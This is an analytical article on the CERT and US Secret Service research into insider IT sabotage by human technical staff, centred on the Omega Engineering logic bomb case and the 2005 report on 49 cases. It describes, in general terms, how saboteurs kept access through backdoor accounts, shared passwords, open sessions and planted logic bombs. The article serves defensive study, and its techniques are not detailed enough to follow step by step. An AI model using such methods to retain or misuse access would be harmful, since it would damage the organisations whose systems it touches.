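# CERT and Secret Service studies of insider IT sabotage by technical staff

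## Sabotage by technical staff before 2002

Insider IT sabotage is the use of computers by a current or former worker mainly to harm their organisation or a person. From 2002, the CERT Program, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University, studied it with the US Secret Service, which investigates financial and computer crime. Their 2005 report covered 49 cases, and CERT went on to build models of how such cases develop. In the typical case, a technical worker is disappointed at work, grows angry, sets up hidden access to the computer systems and often attacks after leaving. It is a newer question whether this pattern fits engineers and administrators at companies that train advanced AI models.

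Most of the vocabulary comes from *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005). An **insider** is a current or former employee or contractor who has, or had, authorised access to an organisation's systems. For example, an application developer laid off just before Christmas got back into his former employer's network three weeks later with an old coworker's password and put pornographic images on the company's web pages. A **privileged user** has more access than an ordinary user. A system administrator, for example, can create accounts and decide what other people may access. A **logic bomb** is hidden code set to do damage at a chosen time or when a chosen event occurs. One insider wrote such code into his employer's main product, set to scatter the letter "i" through customers' data more than six months after he had left. A **backdoor account** is an unauthorised account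 known only to the person who created it. One employee opened remote-access accounts for his supervisor, the chief financial officer and a vice president without telling them, then used the accounts himself after his dismissal.

Sabotage differs from theft and fraud in its aim. A city employee who lost a promotion to finance director committed sabotage when he deleted files from his own and a coworker's computers the day before the new director started. A clerk who copies customer records to sell them commits theft, and one who alters the accounts to pay himself commits fraud. CERT later sorted its cases into these types, and Keeney and colleagues left out incidents whose main motive was money or the taking of information. Some cases are still hard to classify. Their examples include a sole administrator who quit without warning, locked out every user, made the website unreachable, and withheld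 the passwords until the company met his financial demands. Researchers have to judge a person's main motive after the event, and they could have classified his case either way.

### The Omega Engineering case

Omega Engineering made industrial measuring and control instruments for customers that included NASA and the US Navy. Timothy Lloyd joined its plant in Bridgeport, New Jersey, as a machinist in 1985 and worked his way up to running its computer network, according to *Case Study of Insider Sabotage* by the technology journalist Gaudin (2000). The appeal judge, Sloviter (2001), gives the fullest account of the evidence on both sides in *United States of America v. Timothy Lloyd*.

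Prosecution witnesses said that in 1994 or 1995 Lloyd began elbowing and shoving colleagues in the hallways and verbally abusing them. Several rounds of counselling changed nothing. In May 1995 Omega moved him from supervising the department that ran the computer-controlled manufacturing machines to a support post with no staff under him. (The U.S. Department of Justice dated the demotion to August.) His manager, Jim Ferguson, told him it was a lateral move but called it a demotion at the trial. The supervisor's job went to Courtney Walsh, a former subordinate and close friend with whom Lloyd had fallen out.

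Gaudin attributes Lloyd's loss of standing to Omega's growth into a global business, which made the man who had built its network one member of a team. The dates in the judgment complicate this explanation. In September 1995, after he had lost his department and staff, Lloyd installed the network that put all of Omega's information on one central file server. Omega left him in charge of that server, on which the whole plant would depend.

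In late June 1996 Lloyd introduced a "clean up" policy that required manufacturing staff to save their files to the central server and, by the prosecution's account, barred them from making their own backups. Walsh objected that the change could crash the system. Ferguson had already decided to dismiss Lloyd and realized that nobody else would be able to get into the network, so he asked Lloyd to give three other people access. Lloyd never did. Gaudin reports that Lloyd took the backup tape on 1 July. Omega dismissed him on 10 July, after another quarrel with Walsh and a colleague, and had him escorted from the building. Nobody took over the backups or checked the server.

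On the morning of 31 July, the first worker to arrive switched on the file server, and it crashed. More than 1,200 programs were gone, including the instructions for the manufacturing machines. Ferguson kept the machines running on what they had loaded the day before, some of them for weeks, until they ran out of raw material or had made more than the plant could store.

Greg Olson, a data recovery specialist whose firm was called in by Omega, eventually pieced together six lines of code from what remained of the data. The first line checked the date, so that any login after 30 July 1996 would trigger the rest. The code then reached the server through an account that had full rights and no password. A modified copy of a common deletion tool removed every file while displaying the word "fixing", and a final command purged the deleted files to prevent recovery. When Olson tested the code on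 a copy of the server, it did nothing with the date set to 29 or 30 July but deleted everything with the date set to 31 July.

He also found three earlier versions, dated 21 February, 21 April and 30 May 1996. The first two differed from the final code in one line, which directed the deletion at a harmless test folder. Lloyd's time cards showed that he had stayed late on those dates or a few days before. When Secret Service agents searched his home in August, they found two of Omega's backup tapes, both blank. Gaudin writes that someone had reformatted them the day before Ferguson came to the house to plead for them. The same six lines of code were on one of Lloyd's own hard drives, alongside his personal letters.

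Most accounts put Omega's loss at more than $10 million. Its chief financial officer told the court that sales had grown every year since 1962 but fell 9%, or about $10 million, within two years of the crash. He thought the crash was one of the main reasons, "if not the reason". Much of the reported loss is therefore a drop in sales that Omega blamed on the attack, which is a less certain measure than the cost of repairs. The company also laid off 80 workers.

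In May 2000 a jury convicted Lloyd of computer sabotage and acquitted him of transporting stolen equipment. Retellings of the case usually understate the defence's evidence. Nine former employees testified that they had never had a problem with him. His last review had rated him seven out of ten and brought a 4% raise. Ferguson had recommended him warmly to another employer, but told the court that the recommendation was lies. One witness admitted under cross-examination that at least seven employees had top-level access to the network, and a man who had helped install it said that everyone who logged on had such access. Days after the verdict, a juror told the court that she had seen a television report about the "Love Bug" computer virus during deliberations, and the trial judge ordered a new trial.

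The appeals court reinstated the conviction in October 2001. Sloviter relied on evidence the defence had not challenged: the matching code in Lloyd's home, the three tests, his willingness to take a job paying up to $12,000 less, and his telling that new employer on the day of the crash that everybody's job at Omega was in jeopardy. Lloyd has always said he did not do it. In February 2002 the trial judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $2 million, according to Computerworld's *Computer saboteur sentenced to federal prison*.

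The first test came 20 weeks before the dismissal. If Olson dated it correctly, losing the job cannot have given Lloyd the idea. Lloyd did not testify, so the prosecutors had to infer an earlier grievance from the demotion, the review and the modest raise.

Keeney and colleagues open their report with a case that closely resembles Lloyd's at Omega, though they name neither the man nor the firm. A system administrator at a defence manufacturer, angry at his diminished role, moves the company's critical software onto one server and obtains the only backup tapes. After the company dismisses him for abusing coworkers, a logic bomb deletes the software, causing more than $10 million in damage and the loss of some 80 jobs. The report says the administrator got the tapes by intimidating a coworker, a detail that is not in the court record. Gaudin says only that Lloyd asked for Omega's tape and received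 it.

Omega's managers noticed that something was wrong with Lloyd. They warned him, wrote him up, moved him and finally dismissed him. Drawing on Gaudin's reporting, Melara, Sarriegui and colleagues argue in *A System Dynamics Model of an Insider Attack on an Information System* that the managers did not see that his conduct had any bearing on security. The managers treated it as a threat to workplace morale and continued to trust him completely with the computers. Even while begging Lloyd for the tape, Ferguson found it hard to believe that Lloyd would have damaged the system.

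### What researchers knew before the joint study

Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who had worked for the CIA, and his colleagues Eric Shaw and Keven Ruby made the first sustained attempt to explain such people. *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider* describes their two-year study for the Defense Department in the late 1990s, which drew on interviews, case studies and earlier literature. They concentrated on the specialists who design, maintain or run critical systems and left out ordinary computer users. They also excluded "moles", who join an organisation already meaning to harm it, because they wanted to know how a trusted employee turns against an employer.

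Their early results, from 1998, listed characteristics that raise the risk when they occur together: a history of personal and social frustration, especially anger at authority; dependence on computers; loose ethics about other people's data; weak loyalty to the employer; a sense of entitlement; and a lack of empathy. The list did not include introversion, which is too common among computer specialists to identify the dangerous ones, though it may hide signs of trouble from a manager. In *Inside the mind of the insider*, Shaw, Post and Ruby (1999) presented the work to corporate security managers and urged them to screen technical staff for such characteristics.

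The team attributed sabotage to circumstances as well as personal traits. They borrowed a sequence of events from a government study of convicted spies. In that sequence, a vulnerable person comes under acute stress, such as a threatened layoff or a failing marriage, then reacts badly and makes poor decisions, while colleagues and supervisors fail to step in. Supervisors often did nothing because they did not want to lose a skilled employee. Some fired the person, which the team thought was a poor remedy because many spies had acted after leaving their jobs.

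Much of this research anticipated what CERT later modelled, but the evidence was thin. The offender profile came largely from clinical work with known offenders and from surveys of programmers and students, and neither can show how many entitled, frustrated administrators never harm anyone. If an employer had used the profile for screening, no one would have known how often it flagged the wrong people. The research also covered little of offenders' technical behaviour, such as their network activity in the weeks before an attack.

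Surveys had the opposite weakness, because they counted incidents without explaining them. Their figures were also hard to reconcile. In the Computer Security Institute's 1998 survey, run with the FBI, the average insider attack cost $2.7 million, against $56,000 for a break-in from outside. Industry analysts told Gaudin in 2000 that insiders were behind 70% to 90% of attacks on corporate networks. Yet in a 2004 survey of 500 security and law enforcement executives, run by CERT, the Secret Service and *CSO* magazine, only 29% of those who could tell where their attacks came from reported one by an insider, while 71% reported one from outside. The 2000 estimate is a share of attacks, whereas the 2004 percentages are shares of organisations. Unreported incidents affect all of these figures. Keeney and colleagues note that companies keep incidents from the police because the damage is too small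 to prosecute, the evidence is weak or the publicity would hurt them.

### CERT and the Secret Service

The Defense Department set up CERT in 1988 after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the early internet (Carnegie Mellon University, 2006). CERT's staff coordinated responses to break-ins, tracked trends in intruders' methods and trained people to defend their systems. CERT had also begun working with a Defense Department personnel security research centre to study insiders in the armed forces.

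The Secret Service had more experience with assassins than with technical staff who sabotaged their employers' systems. Its Exceptional Case Study Project, finished in 1998, examined 83 people involved in 73 assassinations, attacks and near-attacks between 1949 and 1995. The agency concluded that attackers plan, and that assassination is often the end of a discernible process of thinking and behaviour. If so, someone who knows what to look for may be able to interrupt an attacker. The agency created its National Threat Assessment Center the same year to turn the finding into guidance for its own agents and other police forces.

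The center applied its method to computers with little change. Researchers start from the harm and work backwards to when the person first had the idea, noting what he said and did along the way, online and offline. This suits prevention because it identifies behaviour that a colleague or manager could have seen in time. But because researchers start from attacks, they don't study people who behaved the same way and never attacked.

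Keeney and colleagues explain that the Secret Service joined the study because it had a duty to investigate electronic crime and because weaknesses in information systems could endanger the people and places it protected. CERT worried about insiders who exploit weaknesses they already know, above all in critical infrastructure such as banking, energy and telecommunications, most of which was privately owned. Both saw that research had not yet examined the behaviour and the technology of an incident together. Omega had suffered from a similar problem in practice, since human resources knew about the shoving in the hallways but hardly anyone besides Lloyd knew what was on the server.

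## The joint study of 49 cases, 2002 to 2005

The Insider Threat Study, a joint project of CERT and the Secret Service partly funded by the Department of Homeland Security, led to four reports. The first, in August 2004, covered 23 incidents at banks and other financial firms. According to the Secret Service (2004), insiders with minimal technical skills were behind most of them. Route Fifty's *Secret Service and CERT analyze insider threats* (2004) reported that those insiders had no common profile.

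The sabotage report of May 2005 describes a much more technical group. Keeney and colleagues included only cases in which the insider's main goal was to sabotage part of the organisation or harm a particular person. The insider had a technical job in 86% of these cases, and employers had given nine in ten insiders administrator rights or other privileged access when they hired them.

### How the researchers found and coded the cases

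The researchers searched Lexis-Nexis for news articles and court records and went through the Secret Service's files on computer fraud. An incident qualified if it happened in the United States between 1996 and 2002, at an organisation in one of 13 sectors that the government classed as critical infrastructure. The insider also had to have intentionally exceeded or misused authorised access in a way that affected the security of data, systems or daily business. The project gathered 149 cases of all kinds, and the sabotage report covers 49 of them. Between five and nine of those 49 happened in each of the seven years.

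Researchers from both organisations then worked on every case, tracing it backwards from the damage through investigators' reports, court records and press coverage. When it announced the results, the Secret Service (2005) compared the project with its earlier studies of attacks on public figures and on schools. *Illicit Cyber Activity in the Government Sector* (Kowalski, Conway and colleagues, 2008), the final report of the series, describes the same method and adds arrest and mental health records to the sources. It also explains that the team tried to do at least one interview per case, because documents often left out the social side of the story.

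From this material the researchers answered several hundred questions about each case. Some were about behaviour, such as whether the insider had a plan, had told anyone he wanted to do harm, or had a disciplinary record. Others were technical, such as what access the insider had at the time and which system logs identified him. The researchers recorded the insider's motive, such as revenge, separately from his goal, such as ruining the company's reputation.

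For the sabotage report, the researchers interviewed representatives of 25 companies and 39 law enforcement or prosecutorial agencies, but only one of the insiders. Under the project's rules, they could use what an insider told them only if another source confirmed it. This was a sensible precaution against self-serving stories, but it also means that most of the report's information about the saboteurs' feelings came from the employers they had attacked and the officials who had pursued them. Keeney and colleagues state that 85% of the insiders did not consider how severe the consequences might be. Confessions and court statements may support some of that figure, but it is a bold claim about the thinking of some 40 people, given that the researchers had interviewed only one insider.

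Some answers were missing from the files, so each percentage is a share of the cases with an answer. The authors say they add a footnote wherever more than a tenth of the answers were missing, as with age, which they had for only 43 of the 49 insiders, and disciplinary records, which they had for 42. By that rule, a figure for the whole sample without a footnote rests on at least 45 cases, and a single case moves it by about two percentage points. Figures for subgroups are less reliable because they rest on fewer people, about 29 in the case of former workers.

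Keeney and colleagues warn that their cases "may or may not be representative" of those that never reached the press, the courts or the Secret Service, and they present their findings as true only of the known cases. Employers called in the police in 96% of the cases and filed civil lawsuits in the rest. Prosecutors criminally charged 90% of the insiders. Of those charged, 83% pleaded guilty or lost at trial, and courts sent 42% to prison for terms of two to 41 months, the longest of which matches Timothy Lloyd's.

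These were therefore saboteurs whose employers noticed the damage, worked out who had done it and decided to involve outsiders. Many companies do not take the last step, as the authors point out. Cases are also lost at the first two steps. If an administrator sabotages a system so subtly that everyone blames a software fault, the case never enters a database. When a server fails for no obvious reason, investigators have good reason to look first at whoever left on bad terms. A saboteur with no known grudge therefore has a better chance of escaping, which raises the share of known saboteurs with grudges. The size of this effect is unknown because undetected and unsolved cases are missing from the data.

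For the government report, the team began with 53 incidents and dropped 17, either because no insider was responsible or because the team could not find out enough about what had happened.

### The insiders and their employers

System administrators made up 38% of the saboteurs, programmers 21%, and engineers and IT specialists 14% each. The rest included editors, managers, auditors and two customer service representatives. Most (77%) had worked full time. By the time of the attack, 59% had left the organisation. Employers had fired 48% of those who left and laid off 7%, while 38% had resigned.

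All but two of the insiders were men (96%). They were 17 to 60 years old, with an average age of 32, and about half were married. Thirty percent had an arrest record, including 18% arrested for violent offences, 11% for alcohol or drug offences and 11% for theft.

In 63% of the cases the victim was in information and telecommunications. Government bodies accounted for 16% and banking and finance for 8%, with a few cases in food, public health, defence and postal services. The sample contains no power stations or waterworks, although the report's title refers to "critical infrastructure". Many of the employers were small. Of the 46 whose size the researchers could establish, 19 had 100 employees or fewer, eight had 101 to 500, and seven had over 50,000.

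Small firms may well be more vulnerable to sabotage, since a firm with 60 staff may have one person who understands its network and nobody able to check that person's work. The figures are not enough to confirm this, because most American firms are small and the report includes no count of small firms that went unharmed.

Keeney and colleagues conclude that there is no demographic profile of a malicious insider, citing the range of people in their cases. The saboteurs ranged from teenagers to people near retirement, included both sexes, and held jobs from graphic artist to executive. Some were still in their jobs and others had left. The details above nevertheless suggest a man of about 30 who ran the computers and had recently lost his job, and *Revenge of the nerds*, an article in the trade magazine FCW, presented the report in those terms. It opened with the line "Hell hath no fury like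 a computer geek scorned."

That argument is not very convincing for this sample, because a group that is 96% male and 86% technical has a fairly clear demographic profile, even with exceptions. The conclusion is still right, but for an unstated reason. The percentages give the share of saboteurs who were men in technical jobs, while an employer needs to know the share of men in technical jobs who become saboteurs, which must be tiny. Men held roughly three quarters of American computer jobs at the time, and administrators had the power to wreck a system, so much of the pattern reflects who was in a position to do this kind of damage, and the profile would fit most of an IT department.

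The project's other cases also show that insiders' characteristics depend heavily on the crime they commit. In the government report, where 21 of the 36 incidents were fraud, half the insiders were women, 58% worked in administrative and support jobs, and 90% were still employed at the time. The share with an arrest record was 31%, almost the same as among the saboteurs. These arrest figures are hard to interpret because neither report compares them with the rate among ordinary staff in similar jobs.

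Keeney and colleagues want employers to train their staff to look for behaviour such as threats against the organisation, boasts about the damage one could do, talk of plans to work against it, and attempts to get colleagues' passwords or to gain access by trickery. How useful this advice is depends on how often saboteurs behave in these ways beforehand and whether people who notice report it.

### Grievance and revenge

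In 92% of the cases a specific event or series of events set off the attack. Eighty-five percent of the insiders already had a grievance, and in 92% of those cases it concerned the employer, a supervisor or a coworker. Revenge was at least part of the motive for 84%. Fewer wanted to settle a particular grievance or issue (41%), win respect (12%), or protest against company policies (12%) or culture (12%). More than half had several motives.

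Later accounts have often reported these figures imprecisely. FCW, for example, attributed 92% of the attacks to a negative event at work, but that figure covers any specific trigger, not only those at work. The work-related triggers the study lists are termination of employment (47%), a dispute with an employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%), which add up to 80%. The study does not break down the remainder.

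Employers had fired or laid off only about 16 of the 49 insiders, or one in three, before the attack. If termination set off nearly half the attacks, "termination" must include some resignations, or dismissals that the insider could see coming.

An attack can come on the same day as the event that triggers it. One company noticed that its graphic artist was good with computers and asked him to build its website. Some months later it reprimanded him for absenteeism, and the president told him he faced suspension. That same day he got into the network from outside, deleted information and put other text and images on the site. He later told the police he did it because he was angry about the suspension. The threat of suspension explains this attack well. Lloyd's dismissal from Omega Engineering may explain only the timing of his attack, since tests of the deletion code apparently began months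 earlier.

Not every saboteur was angry. One well-respected employee had no complaint against anyone, but he was proud of his standing in the company and was falling behind on his deadlines. To hide the delay, he sabotaged his project by shutting down programs, reformatting disks and cutting cables so that the test servers failed. A manager watching for resentment would see no warning signs in such a person, and investigators would be slow to suspect him.

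The report's longest account of a grievance is about a database expert, one of the two women in the sample. In more than four years at her organisation, she had earned excellent reviews, commendations from management and a nomination for its executive training programme. She then filed several complaints with human resources about her male supervisor and male coworkers. She said they made sexual remarks, overrode her decisions about the databases and contacted her team's contractors about her projects without telling her.

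Human resources took no action, and the coworkers carried on. Over the next two years her reviews worsened sharply and the organisation demoted her. When she complained again to her supervisor, the organisation suspended her for insubordination. Almost a year after her written complaint, she resigned and took a job elsewhere. Two months into the new job, she learned that her old employer had forwarded only the recent, negative reviews. She logged in through one of the database administrators' shared accounts and deleted critical data. The backups happened to be faulty, and 115 employees spent a combined 1,800 hours recovering and re-entering the data.

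In *Cybercrime*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee as director of the FBI, Freeh (2000) had described what is very probably the same attack. The database held personnel records for the US Coast Guard, and the repair took the same 115 employees just over 1,800 hours. Freeh offered the case as an example of the "disgruntled insider" but did not mention the woman's complaints. He said she had received five months in prison and five months of home detention and had to pay $35,000 in restitution.

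Keeney and colleagues do not say whether any investigation upheld her allegations, but they state as fact that human resources did nothing and that the conduct continued. If so, she had good reason to be angry. That doesn't excuse the attack, which fell largely on colleagues who had done nothing to her, but it does affect how the statistics should be interpreted. On the researchers' questionnaire she would count as someone with a work grievance, a disciplinary record, a demotion, a history of voicing negative feelings and a desire for revenge. Her managers had themselves demoted and suspended her. If they had consulted a list of warning signs at the time, they could easily have decided to watch her more closely, when she needed someone to look into her complaint.

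The case also tests one of the report's main recommendations, that employers set up formal grievance procedures, on the reasoning that people who can get a hearing have less cause to retaliate. She had used the formal channel repeatedly, and each attempt left her worse off. A grievance procedure may be more dangerous than none if nobody acts on the complaints, because it gives an employee written proof that the organisation knew about them.

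The authors also recommend that managers approach anyone who has suffered a setback at work, ask how it has affected them and find out what options they think they have. They suggest making this a standing policy so that the employee does not feel singled out. This would have come closer to helping in the database expert's case, but her final setback came after she had left, when no manager had any reason to speak to her.

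### Warning signs and who saw them

Eighty percent of the saboteurs had drawn attention for concerning or inappropriate behaviour before the attack, and in nearly all of those cases someone at work had noticed it. The behaviour was mostly ordinary, such as lateness, unexplained absence, arguments with coworkers and poor performance. This weakens the finding because every large workplace has people who are late and quarrelsome. People also recall such behaviour more easily after a colleague has carried out an attack.

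Behaviour that stood out had consequences for 74% of the people who showed it, or about 59% of all the saboteurs. Only 31% of the 42 insiders with known records had been formally disciplined. The two figures have different bases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that managers dealt with many of these people informally and left little on file for later managers or security staff.

The insiders' resentment was harder to see than their bad behaviour. Although 85% of them had a grievance, other people regarded only 57% as disgruntled, so more than a quarter had a grievance but were not seen as disgruntled.

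Others made no secret of it. One man, who installed equipment and helped colleagues with their computers, emailed his employer that he would handle modem problems "with very little effort and no attention to detail". He wrote to a coworker that he might end up beating the owner. After he resigned, the owner let him keep an email account as a paying customer. Several weeks later he used bogus accounts he had created to change the administrative passwords and delete the billing system and two databases. He had told a relative and a former coworker by email that he intended to harm the company.

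Fifty-eight percent of the insiders expressed negative feelings, grievances or an interest in causing harm, much more often to a third party (69%) than to the organisation or person concerned (39%). Nearly all of them did so in speech, and only 12% used email. In 20% of the cases, the insider directly threatened harm. All of these insiders made the threat to people whom the attack would not affect, and only one also made it to the target.

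In 31% of the cases, someone else had information about the insider's plans, intentions or activities. Coworkers had it in about nine cases, friends in about three, and family members in two.

Sixty-two percent of the insiders had developed plans to do harm. The rest, as far as anyone could establish, acted on the spur of the moment. In 47% of the cases the insider took some open step in preparation, such as stealing copies of backups, and in 27% the steps were technical, such as testing a logic bomb. The researchers judged that someone could have noticed the planning in 37% of the cases, or about 18. In about 16 of those, at least some of the signs were on the computers, where a colleague sitting nearby would not have seen them. In the other two or so, the signs were entirely offline.

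The project has no comparison group of angry employees who did no harm. The closest it comes to one is the government report, where most of the insiders committed fraud. The figures below come from the two reports.

| | Sabotage report (49 cases) | Government report (36 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenge as a motive | 84% | 24% |
| Worrying behaviour that others noticed | 80% | 43% |
| Negative feelings or grievances expressed to others | 58% | 21% |
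| Reputation as disgruntled | 57% | 21% |
| Direct threat of harm | 20% | 9% |
| Plans made in advance | 62% | 88% |

The saboteurs were much more conspicuous than the government insiders and less likely to plan. The true contrast with fraud is probably larger, because the samples overlap, with a third of the government incidents involving sabotage. The contrast makes sense, because a clerk who is secretly selling driving licences has good reason to seem content. It supports the idea that visible anger is linked to sabotage in particular. An employer cannot use it to work out how many angry administrators are dangerous, and later researchers had to approach that question in other ways.

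A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it, and the case of one network manager shows how many things can prevent that. He joined his company as a network engineer and was in charge of the network within a few months. Coworkers noticed that he left work without telling anyone, and slipped out whenever management had gone early or was out of town. He set up a webcam in the computer room with a view of everyone, watched his colleagues from home, and phoned them to report what he had seen. He was rumoured to be taking office equipment, and at least once he showed a coworker something he was about to take.

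Nobody reported him. Company representatives told the researchers that his colleagues had seen most of this as normal for an average "weird tech guy". After recent changes in management and staff, the colleagues were also afraid that they might lose their own jobs if they spoke up.

The company eventually dismissed him. It then discovered that he still had some of its equipment and stopped payment on his severance cheque. He phoned a former coworker in a rage and said he had backdoors into the network and would use them to take it down. He later got in and crashed a server, which shut down the company's interstate and foreign business and its communications for two and a half days.

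The coworker first mentioned the threat well after the attack, during a conference call that the researchers had set up for the study. The vice president of information services and many of the others on the call had not heard of it before.

The warning named the target and the method, and it came from a man who had run the network and had just lost money he believed the company owed him. Anyone in the IT department who heard it could have started looking for the backdoors that day. The researchers learned of the threat only because they happened to reach the right person by telephone, and they interviewed people at 25 companies for the 49 cases. The real share of attacks that someone could have foreseen may therefore be higher than 31%.

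Keeney and colleagues advise employers to set up a formal way to report worrying behaviour, perhaps anonymously, keep a record of the reports, and let management, security, human resources and lawyers compare what they know. An anonymous line might have helped the network manager's colleagues, who feared for their jobs. It would have done less to change their assumption that strange conduct is normal in a technical person, and while they believed that, they would have seen nothing to report.

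Sabotage can happen even when the right department has the information. In the case that resembles Omega's, the insider bullied a coworker into giving up the backups. That coworker was apparently the human resources manager, who was already helping to arrange the insider's dismissal.

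## How the saboteurs got in and did the damage

When employers hired the 49 insiders, they gave 57% of them system administrator access and another 33% some other privileged access. Keeney and colleagues found that only 43% still had authorised access when they attacked. Employers had disabled the access of 31%, but had not disabled that of the remaining 26% when they left their jobs.

Neglect explains the 26%, or about 13 people. More surprisingly, about 15 people attacked after their employers had cut off their access. In several cases, the employer had disabled only the account in the person's own name, and technical workers often had other ways in. An **access path** is a sequence of one or more access points (a badge, an account, a password, a remote connection) that leads to a critical system. To keep a former administrator out, an employer has to know about every path and close it.

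One organisation dismissed a system administrator and disabled his account immediately, but it forgot his remote access through the firewall and did not change the password of the root account, the master account on a Unix system. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and colleagues, 2009) gives a fuller account of what is evidently the same attack. The employer was a credit union, and it had never told him that it was unhappy with his work. That night he suspected that his replacement, whom he considered less able, had missed something, so he tried to connect from home. He shut down the main server, which had crashed the previous weekend and taken him two days to restart. His former colleagues needed three days to restore it, and during that time no customer could reach an account. He had needed both the firewall connection and the root password,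 so removing the first or changing the second would probably have stopped him.

Some insiders used access or weaknesses that their employers already knew about. Two organisations deliberately let departing insiders keep limited access, and both insiders used it to attack. Another insider had told management about a system weakness while he worked there. Management never fixed it, and he exploited it after his dismissal.

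### Accounts and passwords that outlasted the job

In 60% of the cases, the insider compromised an account, usually by logging in with someone else's username and password (33%) or through a backdoor account (20%). Some used shared administrator or database accounts (15%) or company-wide accounts (13%), and 30% used their own usernames. Monitoring the compromised accounts would rarely have helped, because in 92% of these cases the account showed no suspicious activity before the first incident.

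A backdoor account stays active after its creator is dismissed because the employer does not know whose it is. The man who opened remote-access accounts for his supervisor, the chief financial officer and a vice president used them for two weeks after his dismissal while he prepared his attack. According to Cappelli and colleagues, the company had hired a contractor specifically to watch for his remote logins, but the contractor missed them, presumably because they appeared under the managers' names.

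An account audit could have exposed him, but only if someone had asked each manager whether the account was theirs. An automatic search for accounts without a current employee would have missed all three, because the managers were real and still worked there. Keeney and colleagues recommend a regular audit in which every owner confirms their accounts.

A later case would have been easier to catch, because checking a name against the personnel records would have exposed it. A network engineer at a retail company created a remote-access token, a small device for logging in, under the name of an employee who did not exist. According to the 2021 edition of the guide from Carnegie Mellon University, he contacted the IT department under the invented name a month after he was fired and persuaded the staff to activate the token. Several months later he used it to delete email mailboxes and virtual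 machines, the software-based computers that ran the company's systems. Recovery took 24 hours and cost more than $200,000.

Audits also have to happen early enough. Keeney and colleagues advise employers to check accounts periodically, and immediately before and after anyone leaves. Cappelli and colleagues warn that if an employer has poor records, an audit at dismissal may be too late, because the insider may have created the account months before. In a large organisation, checking every login, database, email and remote-access account can take a long time, and the former employee can attack before the check is finished.

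An employer may also wrongly think it has regained control. The sole administrator who locked everyone out of his company's systems and demanded money gave up the passwords after two days, but in the meantime he had created a backdoor account. He then used it to run a program that captured other people's passwords as they crossed the network.

When several people share an account, the employer cannot disable it each time one of them leaves, so someone has to change the password and tell the remaining users. The organisation had not changed the password in about 17 (65%) of the 26 cases with information on this. The true share may be lower, because files are more likely to mention an unchanged password when an attacker has used it.

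One company managed its voicemail system through a shared account and forgot to change the password when an employee left. He logged in and redirected certain customers to a pornographic telephone service. To prevent this, an employer needs to list every shared account and everyone who knows its password, and change that password the day any of them leaves.

Such a list would not have stopped a man whose team shared their personal passwords to make testing easier. His employer disabled his access when it fired him, but he logged in as his supervisor and put embarrassing material on clients' websites, particularly those of the best-known clients. Keeney and colleagues therefore suggest asking all of a departing worker's colleagues to change their passwords if there is any chance that they have shared them. The employer has to ask even where sharing is against the rules, and colleagues who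 have done it may be reluctant to admit it.

### Open connections and open doors

Disabling an account stops new logins, but it may not end a session that is already running. One company disabled a software engineer's access just before firing him, but he had logged in from home earlier that week and left the connection open. After his dismissal he went home, found the connection still working, and used it to delete several critical files from the company's manufacturing application. The company lost just over four hours of production before it restored the files from backups. Whoever disables an account also has to find and close its live connections, which takes a few minutes.

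Other former workers entered the workplace in person. A cancer research project kept its data on a single computer with no network connection, so its dismissed administrator could not reach it from home. The organisation cancelled his access card at once, but nobody told the staff that he no longer worked there. When he returned after hours and his card did not work, another employee assumed that it had malfunctioned and let him in. He deleted 18 months of research data.

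### Code that runs after its author has left

Once a logic bomb is in place, it will still run after the employer has collected its author's badge, closed his connections and changed every password. The employer has to keep such code off the system or find it before it runs.

One programmer had administrator access although his job did not involve administration. He used it to plant a logic bomb that interrupted customers' access to the organisation's systems. Under the control known as **least privilege**, people get only the access their work requires. Without administrator rights, he would have had to get the code onto the network through someone else or another person's account.

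Least privilege does little to stop someone whose job is to write the code. The programmer who scattered the letter "i" through customers' data worked for a telecommunications company and was angry that it had announced there would be no bonuses. Cappelli and colleagues describe how he waited until his project leader left a computer unattended and logged in, then used it to add two lines of code to the company's main product. The company's change-tracking system recorded the addition under the project leader's name. The programmer left for another job six months later. CERT's accounts differ on when the code went off. *Programming Techniques Used as an Insider Attack Tool* (Cappelli, Caron and colleagues, 2008) puts it at five months after he left, while Keeney and colleagues put it at more than six.

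The company had a permanent record of the sabotage for about a year before any damage. The record identified the wrong person, but anyone who read the two lines could have asked the project leader what they were for. Cappelli and colleagues found the same weakness in their 2008 paper, where controls on changes might have revealed the insider's alterations in all 15 cases. Some of the organisations had tools that logged changes, but either the tools let people release software without a second person's approval or nobody checked the logs. In the 2009 guide they note that insiders tampered with established software more often than with software under development, apparently because companies relax their reviews once a product is stable.

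A logic bomb can also go off again after its damage has been repaired. One company reprimanded a Unix network administrator and disabled his accounts and remote access. He came back the next business day to resign, but first he got to some restricted workstations, logged in as root, and planted code that wiped three servers several days later. An outside consultant spent five days restoring them, and two days later they lost everything again. On the second visit, the consultants found a destructive program set to run at 3 a.m. every Wednesday.

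The company put its loss at $237,550. A coworker then told the company that he and the administrator had earlier discovered a backdoor on 20 of the restricted workstations. From any of them, a person could become root and reach all of the company's file servers, because the servers accepted connections from those machines without a password. The administrator therefore still had 20 other ways in after his own accounts were disabled.

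Logic bombs are rare. When CERT had collected more than 200 insider cases of all kinds, only 15 involved programming techniques, and six of those involved logic bombs. *Programmers as Malicious Insiders* (Collins, Cappelli and colleagues, 2013) found programming techniques in 49 of more than 700 cases. The figures leave out any such code that failed to run and that nobody found.

In one case, a logic bomb was found before it did any damage. An administrator at a company that managed prescription benefits feared a layoff and hid destructive code among the ordinary maintenance programs. The administrator kept the job but left the code in place. When a programming error stopped it from running on the planned date, the administrator fixed the error and set the code to run a year later. A few months before the new date, a second administrator found it while investigating an unrelated fault. It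 would have wiped more than 70 servers, including a database that pharmacists used to check for dangerous drug interactions. No control had detected the code in more than a year, and the company was lucky that another person with the necessary access and knowledge happened to look.

### Lost and stolen backups

How long a company takes to recover from an attack depends largely on its backups. The manufacturer in the open-connection case had good backups and was working again within hours. Cappelli and colleagues observed that victims without current backups spent weeks re-entering data by hand, and those with no copies needed months or years to reconstruct what they had lost.

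Some insiders made sure that their employer had no copy to restore from, as in the case that resembles Omega's. In another organisation, the lead developer of a critical application kept the only copy of its source code on his company laptop, with very little documentation. After a demotion and a pay cut, he wiped the laptop. The organisation spent several months recovering the code from him and could not update the software in the meantime. A third insider, who was responsible for backups, deleted data that he knew he had not backed up.

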